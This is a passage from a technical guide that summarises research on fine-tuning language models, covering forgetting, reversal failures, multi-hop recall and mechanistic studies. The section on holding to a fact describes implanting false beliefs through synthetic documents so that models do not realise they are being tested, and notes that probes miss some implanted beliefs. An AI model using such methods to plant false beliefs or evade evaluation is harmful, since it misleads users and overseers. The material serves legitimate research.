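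One remedy is to rewrite the text so that the word is less surprising when it appears. Instead of stating that joy is vermilion, a text could say that people link joy to a bright red, the red of ground cinnabar, known as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call these intermediate ideas stepping stones. They rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most spillover, and the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original statements. In PaLM 2, this worked better than plain rewording or adding the statement's logical consequences.

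The other remedy is to discard the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96%, while the model still learned the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Discarding only 4% had little effect. Sun and colleagues found this method by accident and can't explain why it works, so it needs testing on any new model. The stepping stones are easier to use because they change only the training text.

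### Known facts lost while learning new ones

Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it wrongly answer questions it used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests where these errors come from and how to prevent them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it knew well. As the model learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on the test facts again fell, dropping about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

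The forgetting is more likely to come from interference than from new facts using up the model's storage or from fine-tuning teaching it to answer whether or not it knows. Interference happens when a new name has an internal representation similar to those of names the model already knows. To test the other two explanations, the researchers taught the model invented facts about places, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With the random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If storage or a habit of always answering were the main cause, the codes should have done similar damage.

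A developer who wants to teach a task or format rather than new facts can avoid most of the damage by training only the attention matrices. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy after training on the mixed set.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

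Thinking Machines found a weakness in attention-only training that is useful here, because the model learns how to answer but learns almost none of the new facts.

When the new facts do matter, self-distillation works better. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the original on all the facts with the loss

loss = ordinary loss + KL(teacher ‖ student)

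The added term keeps the student's token probabilities close to the teacher's while the ordinary loss teaches the new facts. This teacher doesn't have the new fact in its prompt, unlike the one in O'Neill and colleagues' distillation runs. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as with ordinary training.

Restricting changes to the weights didn't work nearly as well as self-distillation. The researchers tried LoRA at several ranks, weight decay, and penalties for moving away from the earlier weights. These methods all left accuracy on the other known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation, so using LoRA is not enough by itself to protect old facts.

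The remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. An AI judge rated the self-distilled model's answers slightly higher than the ordinary model's, and the attention-only model's somewhat lower. Self-distillation takes more compute per step because the teacher must run on every batch.

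### Forgetting that reverses during training

A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model has lost the facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it only on new people. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily. When they resembled only group B's answers, recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered without further training on group A, and later declined slowly.

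For example, the answers to a model's old facts might be half European cities and half Asian cities, while the answers to the new facts are all European cities. The quickest way to lower the loss is to make European cities more likely in reply to every question. The model then names European cities even when the answer is an Asian city, although it still stores the right answer.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a small two-layer network. They represented the subject of each fact as a mixture of a part common to all subjects and a part of its own:

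kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

Here μ is the common part, eᵢ is the individual part, and α sets how much the subjects share. When the errors on the new facts all point the same way, each gradient step moves the internal states for the old facts in one common direction, at a speed proportional to α. The differences between those states hardly change, so the information about the old facts survives.

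Recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. If the common shift is three times as long as the individual part and at right angles to it, rescaling leaves the individual part at 32% of the total length. Early in training, shrinking the individual parts for the new facts lowers the loss, because they still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers, so shrinking them raises the loss. Further training then reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the later, lasting decline.

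Removing each element of this explanation had the predicted effect. Without normalisation, the small network's recall collapsed and never recovered. When the new answers came from the whole range, forgetting was only gradual. Subtracting the common shift from the transformer's internal states prevented the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored many old facts. But that model's recall recovered during training only when the names in the new facts gave no clue to their answers, so a developer can't count on recovery.

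This kind of shift might also explain some of the forgetting after twenty repeated-statement updates, when the model often answered with content from later facts. Palit and colleagues didn't test that case, though.

The timing of forgetting helps to show whether it is temporary or lasting. If the model loses many old facts at once early in training, and its wrong answers resemble the new ones, it makes sense to continue until it has learned the new facts and then test again. Saving the model at regular intervals lets the developer choose a version saved after the old facts recover but before they slowly decline. Training on new facts with more varied answers should prevent the sudden collapse, but not the gradual loss.

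### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss rises sharply late in training | The learning rate is too high | Lower the rate and reduce it gradually during the run |
| LoRA starts well but then falls behind full fine-tuning | The adapter is too small | Raise the rank and include the feed-forward matrices |
| The model follows general instructions less well | Too many epochs on narrow data | Use fewer epochs and mix in general examples |
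| A new word appears in unrelated answers | The word was very unlikely in its training text | Add stepping stones to the text, or discard the largest 8% of weight changes |
| Known facts disappear as the model learns similar new ones | Interference between similar names | Use self-distillation, or train only attention if the new facts don't matter |
| Many old facts disappear early, before the model learns the new ones | A common shift towards the new answers | Keep training and test again, or widen the range of new answers |

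## Checking that the model learned the concept and not only the sentences

A model can recite its training sentences without being able to use the facts in them, so checking what it learned takes several kinds of question. A model that does well on one kind may still fail another.

### Six tests for one invented concept

The table uses Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The tests run roughly from weakest to strongest, and only the first should repeat text from the training file.

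| Test | Example question | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the training text | Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below … | The model hasn't stored even the sentence, so it needs more exposures or a higher learning rate |
| Paraphrase | How cold must it get before a bar of Zorvathine turns liquid? | Recall depends on the wording of the training examples |
| Reversal | Which metal is solid in a warm room but liquid in a deep freeze? | The model can get from the name to the property but not back |
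| Application | Someone leaves Zorvathine screws outside overnight at −25 °C. What will they find in the morning? | The model can state the rule but doesn't use it |
| Combination | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? | The model can't connect the rule to other things it knows |
| Challenge | Metals melt when heated, not when cooled. Are you sure about Zorvathine? | The model gives up the fact under pressure |

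It helps to run all six tests before training too, since some answers are easy to guess. Each test also needs more than a handful of questions, because a short test can make the model look better than it is. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time will get at least nine out of ten questions right about 15% of the time.

### Reciting a text and knowing what it says

Verbatim memory and factual knowledge can develop separately. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and describe them in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. They trained Llama 3 and Gemma base models on a mix of these documents and ordinary web text, which made up 95% of the mix. They tested verbatim memory by checking whether a model could reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly, and tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions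 that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

In the main runs, accuracy on the questions rose within 500 steps. By then the models had seen each document fewer than five times, and even the strongest couldn't yet recite all of them. When the researchers instead trained Llama-3.1-8B on the structured lists of facts that GPT-4o had used to write the documents, the model fitted the lists almost perfectly but improved least on the questions.

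This fits the evidence that varied wording helps, but two other differences may have contributed. There were far fewer lists than documents, so training repeated each list more often. The questions also came from the documents, which may include details missing from the lists.

Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events the researchers had left out of training as on questions about the trained events. The model had apparently learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like, which helped it pick plausible answers. A developer can correct for this by writing questions about a second invented metal that never appears in training. If accuracy rises from 25% to 70% on Zorvathine and from 25% to 45% on the other metal, only 25 of the 45 points gained on Zorvathine reflect knowledge of it.

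A model can also overfit and still score well on paraphrases. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach five models recent news and facts about invented people. After 30 epochs, the OpenAI models answered the training questions almost perfectly and did well on reworded news questions. But every model did poorly when the researchers changed the year in a question to a future one, where the model should have declined to answer. For Zorvathine, a similar check is to ask about a metal with a slightly different name.

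The five models averaged 37% on new questions about new facts. The two Gemini models lowered the average because they failed to learn even the training questions.

### Reversing a fact

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem with reversed questions in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 30 facts about invented celebrities, each worded 30 ways. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions containing the description. When they put the name first, the model almost never answered those questions correctly, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 documents didn't help.

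The cause lies in what the loss rewards. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" raises the probability of the film given the name. The question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" needs the probability of the name given the film. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(name | film) = p(film | name) × p(name) ÷ p(film)

But ordinary training doesn't ensure that the model's answers follow this rule. The model computes the two probabilities from different inputs, so training that changes one may not change the other.

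Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem in knowledge from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a parent of a real celebrity 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

Newer models still have trouble reversing facts they learn in one direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) report almost no correct reversals by Gemma-3 4B after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the training set showed many other facts in both directions. They then put a copy of each training sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on the celebrity facts and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense things. When they never hid the name, accuracy fell back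 to zero. The method therefore works by making the model practise producing the name from the description. It doesn't seem to teach a general ability to reverse facts.

Other remedies give the model practice in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The pretraining method also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports accuracy of about 80% on one reversal task for GLM, which is pretrained to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama.

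The recipe for Zorvathine already includes reversed questions about melting, so another question of that kind tests only whether the model can handle a new wording. To test reversal itself, the developer needs another property of the metal, such as its colour, that appears in the training file in one direction only.

### Using a rule, and inferring one that nobody stated

Wu and colleagues used simple yes-or-no questions to test whether models could apply what they had learned. After a model had learned a person's weight, for example, they asked it whether that person weighed over 150 pounds. The largest improvement was from 38% to 45%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Models did not improve on questions about which of two people was heavier. Training used one question per fact, so more varied examples might have helped here too.

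A more demanding test leaves the rule out of the training data and checks whether the model can infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for one epoch on examples that each gave a small clue to a hidden rule or value. They then asked the model about the rule or value directly, without letting it write out its reasoning.

| Task | One training example | Training examples | Result |
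|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cities | The distance from "City 50337" to a known city | 25,225 for five cities | Named the hidden city 56% of the time |
| Functions | The output of a function with a meaningless name | 96,000 for 19 functions | Defined most of the simple functions, but struggled when they both multiplied and added |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | 6,000 | Picked the right pair more often than chance, but not reliably |
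| Hidden bits | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Up to 32,000 | Gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

In a fifth task, the model saw the results of single coin flips and had to work out how biased each coin was. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence, so no single example could reveal the answer. The model's stated probabilities were inaccurate, but they leaned toward the correct answer in 22 of 24 training runs.

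Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. They also found that putting up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt worked worse than fine-tuning, though they didn't try to optimise the prompts. They didn't look for the smallest training set that would work, so the numbers in the table are not minimum requirements.

The models could also invert the functions, giving an input for a stated output, although they had seen only the opposite order. This is consistent with the reversal curse, because a model that has learned that a function adds 14 can use its existing ability to subtract 14, whereas an arbitrary name gives it nothing to calculate from.

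For Zorvathine, the equivalent training file would contain only observations, such as a bar that was solid at 5 °C and a puddle at −14 °C. In the test, the model would have to state the rule and the melting point.

### Combining two facts

Models often fail to combine two newly learned facts if they have to answer immediately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with 693 invented sets of facts, each stating whom a person had married and where the spouse was born. The test asked where the person's spouse was born, so the model had to find the spouse's name first.

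Training included both single facts and worked answers to the combined question for 450 of the sets, but only the single facts for the other 243. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o learned the single facts. On the 243 untaught combinations, they did well when they could reason in writing but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Two changes to Llama's training didn't help. One was meant to store the facts in the right order across its layers, and the other was meant to encourage it to retrieve the spouse's name.

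However, models could answer immediately when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

Later work with smaller models suggests that combining facts depends on practice with the particular people involved. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. With ordinary biographies, the models correctly answered about 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as "When was this person's friend born?" A model with 774 million parameters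 did no better than one with 124 million.

The researchers then added sentences that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mix of added sentences, average accuracy on new questions combining facts about those people reached 78%, but it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and Karmim and colleagues tested only immediate answers. Larger models may do better. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues found that the gap between immediate and written answers seemed to shrink with model size, although the larger models may simply have seen more of the combined facts in pretraining.

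The liquid nitrogen question combines a new fact with one from pretraining, so a model may be able to answer it immediately. A harder test is to teach the model, in separate examples, that an invented bell is made of Zorvathine, and then ask whether the bell stays solid at −30 °C. This test is worth running both with and without written reasoning. If the model fails only without written reasoning, it has learned the facts, and letting it reason before it answers is probably easier than training it further.

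### Holding to a fact when challenged

Researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example to study how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deep such beliefs go. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the false claim as true. For each of 24 false facts, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with LoRA on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

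They tested whether the model used the fact in practical tasks, in reasoning about its consequences and in rough numerical estimates. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write software for a smart oven. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.

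| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held |
| Plausible earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held |
| Technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held |
| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny |

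The first result is the least surprising, because the original model already found many of those claims plausible. The gravity example shows why a single test isn't enough. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Facts given only in the prompt usually influenced the model's work too, but it often abandoned them when challenged.

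Slocum and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on six facts with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the trained beliefs. They also trained classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B to separate true facts from implanted false ones. The classifiers didn't detect any of the false events set after the training cutoff or three of the five plausible earlier ones, but they did detect the less plausible claims.

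The beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible facts, training on far fewer documents and repeating them more often did not weaken the belief. For one implausible fact, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of training steps reduced the share of answers that agreed with the fact from 80% to 50%. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, greater variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its reasoning about consequences.

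These amounts are hundreds of times larger than the 24 short examples O'Neill and colleagues used to teach an invented fact. But Slocum and colleagues were overwriting existing beliefs with detailed stories, and they tested the new beliefs much harder. No existing text gives Zorvathine a different melting point, so the model has no conflicting fact about it to unlearn, although the rule does contradict what it has learned about metals. Twenty-four examples may be enough for the first few tests but not for the challenge.

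If the model abandons what it learned about Zorvathine when challenged, it helps to challenge it the same way about a true fact it knows well. A model that abandons both is too ready to agree with users, and more documents about Zorvathine won't fix that.

Training on one false fact at a time is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to teach a model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it describes. They tested the model on new facts and counted an answer only if it used the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The share of simple questions the model answered this way rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

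These beliefs were less resistant to challenge than those from training on a single fact. But the single-fact models lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. A useful check after implanting a fact is therefore to ask the model whether some other invented river or mineral is real.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the model's scores on several tests but made those scores harder to trust, because the training rewarded almost the same behavior that the tests measured. For the same reason, a developer who adds training examples to fix a failed test should write new questions before testing again.

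### Adding one word and nothing else

Another way to teach a concept is to add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. For each concept, they added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to 700 questions, with an invented token in place of "~short", and paired each question with three answers that showed the concept, making 2,100 examples. They trained with a variant of DPO that has an extra term to raise the probability of the preferred answer, which guards against likelihood displacement.

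To measure success, they calculated how much of the difference between the original model's answers and the training answers the new word made up:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (training score − original score)

The average was 92% across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. Long answers were the exception, at 36%. Putting ten examples in Gemma's prompt worked much less well, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, learned the concepts well that way.

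Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared the method with LoRA in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They taught Mistral 7B two styles, using 1,030 examples for each.

| Method | Weights trained | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, child-friendly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction in the prompt | 0 | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 4,096 | 95.5% | 69.2% |
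| Rank-8 LoRA | 3.4 million | −16.5% | 60.3% |

The negative score comes mainly from answers in which the LoRA model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The model closed 86.9% of the gap when measured by the median answer. The comparison also put LoRA at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues adapted only some of the attention matrices and used a learning rate of 0.0001 for both methods. That is a tenth of the rate that worked best for LoRA in O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge's experiments. A new word has one clear advantage, since the model behaves normally whenever the prompt leaves the word out.

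The new word may name a concept that the model already had rather than add one. The rest of the network is frozen, so the word can only bring out behaviour that the network could already produce from some input. In most of these tests, ordinary English could bring out the same behaviour. The plain instruction did about as well as the new word for short answers and better for child-friendly ones.

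Hewitt and colleagues found something similar by asking Gemma to describe its new words. Gemma had never seen definitions of them, but it described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". When another model turned such descriptions into instructions, the instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, close to the 92% for the words themselves. For long answers, the instruction and the new word did about equally badly, so the problem there may be the model rather than the word.

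Some of the descriptions would have been hard for a person to guess. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers.

The best evidence that a new word can do more than rename a familiar idea comes from a word for answers that Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference answer, a concept with no ordinary name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt. The new word's vector can take values that no existing word has, so it can pick out a combination of features that is hard to request in English, but the network must already be able to produce those features.

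Hewitt and colleagues taught styles and topics, not facts about an invented thing like Zorvathine. A single word's vector has enough capacity for such facts, since it can hold far more information than Zorvathine's melting point. Running the six tests on a model that had learned Zorvathine only as a new word would show how much of the concept the model could build from what it already knew.

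## What changes inside the network

Testing a model's answers shows what it has learned, but not whether training built something new in the network or changed how the network uses parts it already had. To find out, researchers examine the gradients, weights and internal states.

### How one step changes every other answer

For a small gradient step, a short calculation predicts how much training on one example changes the probability of any other answer.

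Let g₁ be the gradient of the log-probability of the trained answer, g₂ the gradient for any other answer to any prompt, and η the learning rate. The loss is the negative log-probability, so a step that lowers the loss moves the weights along g₁:

new weights = old weights + η × g₁

When the weights change a little, the log-probability of an answer changes by roughly its gradient times that change. For the other answer, this gives

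change in log p₂ ≈ η × (g₁ · g₂)

The inner product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is large when both answers depend on the same weights in the same way, zero when they depend on different weights, and negative when raising one lowers the other.

Take a network with only two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. The trained answer has the gradient (3, 0), and another answer has (1, 2). The step adds 0.1 × (3, 0) = (0.3, 0) to the weights, so the log-probabilities change by about

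trained answer: 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 0 × 0) = 0.9

other answer: 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 0 × 2) = 0.3

The trained answer becomes e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as likely. The other answer becomes e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely, although the model never trained on it. The probability of an answer with the gradient (−1, 2) would fall to 0.74 times its old value.

Ren and Sutherland approximate how a training step on one example changes a language model's prediction for another input. The change is a product of three factors: how far the model's prediction is from the trained answer, how similar the two inputs are to the network, and how changes in the scores translate into changes in probability. The approximation's error in each step is roughly proportional to the square of the learning rate. In their example, training a small network for reading handwritten digits on a 4 makes it more likely to read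 a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

### Why existing features make learning fast

A feature is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to something in the text, such as a mention of cold. In the output layer, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the vector that the model uses to score it is (1 − p) × h, where h is the internal state and p is the token's current probability. For two prompts with the same right answer, these gradients have the inner product

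(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × (h₁ · h₂)

Training on one prompt has a large effect on the model's response to another when the same features are active on both. If a model represents two wordings of a question similarly, training on one also teaches it the other. If it doesn't, training on one wording mainly improves the response to that wording until the model builds a shared representation. Models trained from scratch build one during the long plateau before recall.

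Suppose a developer trains a model on 24 wordings of a fact. Each wording's gradient has a part of length 1 that all wordings share and a part of length 2 that is unique to it and at right angles to everything else. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on each wording raises the log-probability of the right answer to an untrained wording by 24 × 0.1 × 1² = 2.4, which makes that answer 11 times as likely.

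If the developer trains on one wording 24 times instead, the formula gives the same 2.4, but the gradient shrinks as the probability of the trained answer approaches 1. Each step adds 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5 to the log-probability of the trained wording. If that starts at −5, a probability of 0.7%, it nears its maximum of 0 after about ten steps, when the new wording has gained only 1.0. This may be one reason varied examples teach facts better than repeated ones. The calculation is simplified, since real gradients also change direction during training.

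### When the approximation fails

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this approximation can describe a whole training run, not just one step. For this to work, the gradients must predict the changes in the model's output well and stay about the same throughout training. A program can then predict the result of fine-tuning from gradients measured before it starts.

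The experiments compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier that used only the model's gradients from before training. The model was RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters and fills in missing words. Each of the 14 classification tasks was written as a blank to fill, such as "It was [great/terrible]" after a film review, and had 16 or 64 training examples per class. The table shows four of the results with 16 examples per class.

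| Task | Fine-tuning | Starting gradients only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Topic of news stories | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% | 57.8% |
| Type of question | 80.3% | 56.0% |

Both conditions held consistently on 8 of the 14 tasks. The standard was fairly loose, because the linear approximation only had to reproduce half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

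The approximation tended to fail when the prompt didn't resemble ordinary text. In the question-type task, the prompt added only a colon, which did little to indicate the task. Malladi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a very wide network stays close to linear if pretraining has already prepared it for the task, because its weights then need to change very little. A high learning rate can also make the approximation fail. In the news-topic task, the starting gradients were good enough to solve the task, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser worked best at a learning rate too high for the approximation to hold.

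In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalised movement away from the starting weights to keep training closer to linear. When they trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA to judge whether sentences were grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the gap between the model's outputs and the linear prediction from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On film reviews, the same penalty reduced the gap, but a much weaker one increased it. Most of this evidence comes from small models, though *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes a check on LLaMA-3-8B.

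When the approximation holds, a few dozen examples can be enough because the model only has to combine its existing features differently. It can still store a new fact this way, for example by linking its existing feature for a person to its existing feature for a city. But a model can't form new features while its gradients stay fixed, so any new ones would have to appear where the approximation no longer holds.

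### Thin wrappers over old abilities

In 2023 and 2024, several teams looked for the parts of a network that fine-tuning changes. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count how often a letter appeared in a string. During pretraining, the models mostly counted a's. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count b's, using strings that usually had exactly one more b than a, so a model could usually get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

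Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining learned this shortcut. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons from such a model, it could count a's again and got worse at the new task. Simple classifiers could also predict the number of a's from the model's internal states. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper because it changes an old ability's output but leaves the ability intact.

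Further training also restored the old ability. Models that had counted b's often in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the 4,500 taken by a model that had never learned to count a's. That model also needed a higher learning rate.

The results were similar for models that wrote short children's stories and had been fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. Two of these models put a twist in only 12% of their stories, the same as a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two models reached 44% and 56%, while the comparison model reached 31%. The comparison model caught up by 3,000 steps, with 81%.

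These experiments are good evidence that a model can perform poorly on a task and still have the ability to do it. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds nothing, because the models could use an old ability as a shortcut on the counting data, and the story training only discouraged an ability they already had. Some models did learn to count b's properly during fine-tuning, if they had seen enough examples in pretraining and the shortcut sometimes failed.

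### The same circuit, with additions

A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues looked for the circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to keep track of objects. The prompt listed seven objects and the boxes they were in, and the model had to name the object in one of the boxes.

To find the circuit, the researchers ran the model on a normal prompt and replaced some of its internal signals with those from a scrambled prompt. If replacing a signal lowered the probability of the right answer, that signal mattered. They identified 72 attention heads this way, the separate units within the attention layers. They then kept only these heads active in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the output of all the others with an average.

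| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random groups with the same number of attention heads scored almost zero. In all four models, the circuit worked by tracking the position of the correct object in the text. Copying internal signals from the fine-tuned circuits into LLaMA-7B improved its performance, which supports the conclusion that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

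But the original circuit of 72 heads accounts for less than half of the improvement. Arithmetic training raised the model's accuracy by 16 percentage points, while accuracy using those heads alone rose by 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models themselves, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones. Fine-tuning had therefore brought in many heads that already existed in LLaMA-7B but weren't part of its circuit for this task.

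### Bypassing toxic features

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less likely to write insults and obscenities. Each feed-forward layer in a transformer adds many stored vectors to the internal state:

output = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

Here x is the current internal state, and σ is a function that is close to zero unless x matches the key kᵢ. The better the match, the more of the vector vᵢ the layer adds. Lee and colleagues found 128 of these vectors closely aligned with toxic text, and the ones they examined made toxic words more likely.

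Training converged after about 6,000 preference pairs, and the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Small changes to weights throughout the network together moved the internal state away from the keys of the toxic vectors, so it matched them less often. The vectors and their keys hardly changed, and reactivating the vectors made the model toxic again.

The researchers also reduced toxicity without any training, by subtracting a single toxic direction from the original model's final internal state. This lowered the toxicity score to 0.245, achieving about 85% of the reduction that DPO produced with 6,000 pairs. The two methods had similar effects on how well the model predicted ordinary text. But DPO only had to suppress something the model could already do, so the study can't show how a model learns something unfamiliar.

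### Tests of these ideas in 2026

Chopra compared the internal states of Gemma 3 1B before and after supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a task, such as logical inference, school maths or refusing harmful requests. Another task, using software tools, had only 50 examples. The internal states still pointed in nearly the same direction after fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means no change in direction. A similarity of 0.96 is a larger change than it sounds, because two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 28% of their length.

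Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state into a few active features from a large dictionary. The similarity measured with these features fell to 0.557 in a late layer after training on logical inference. In an early layer, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in how the states changed, depending on the task. In the late layer, the top direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. The changes therefore reached far more of the network's features than a wrapper of 5 to 15 neurons would suggest.

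Some of Chopra's more specific findings rest on very few features. Code-related features made up 40% of those most disrupted by the logic task in the late layer, but this was four features out of ten. Chopra also reports that training on refusals mainly affected early layers, based on 30 disrupted features there and 10 in the late layer. But the method selected ten features for each unusual direction, so these totals only show that it found three such directions in one layer and one in the other.

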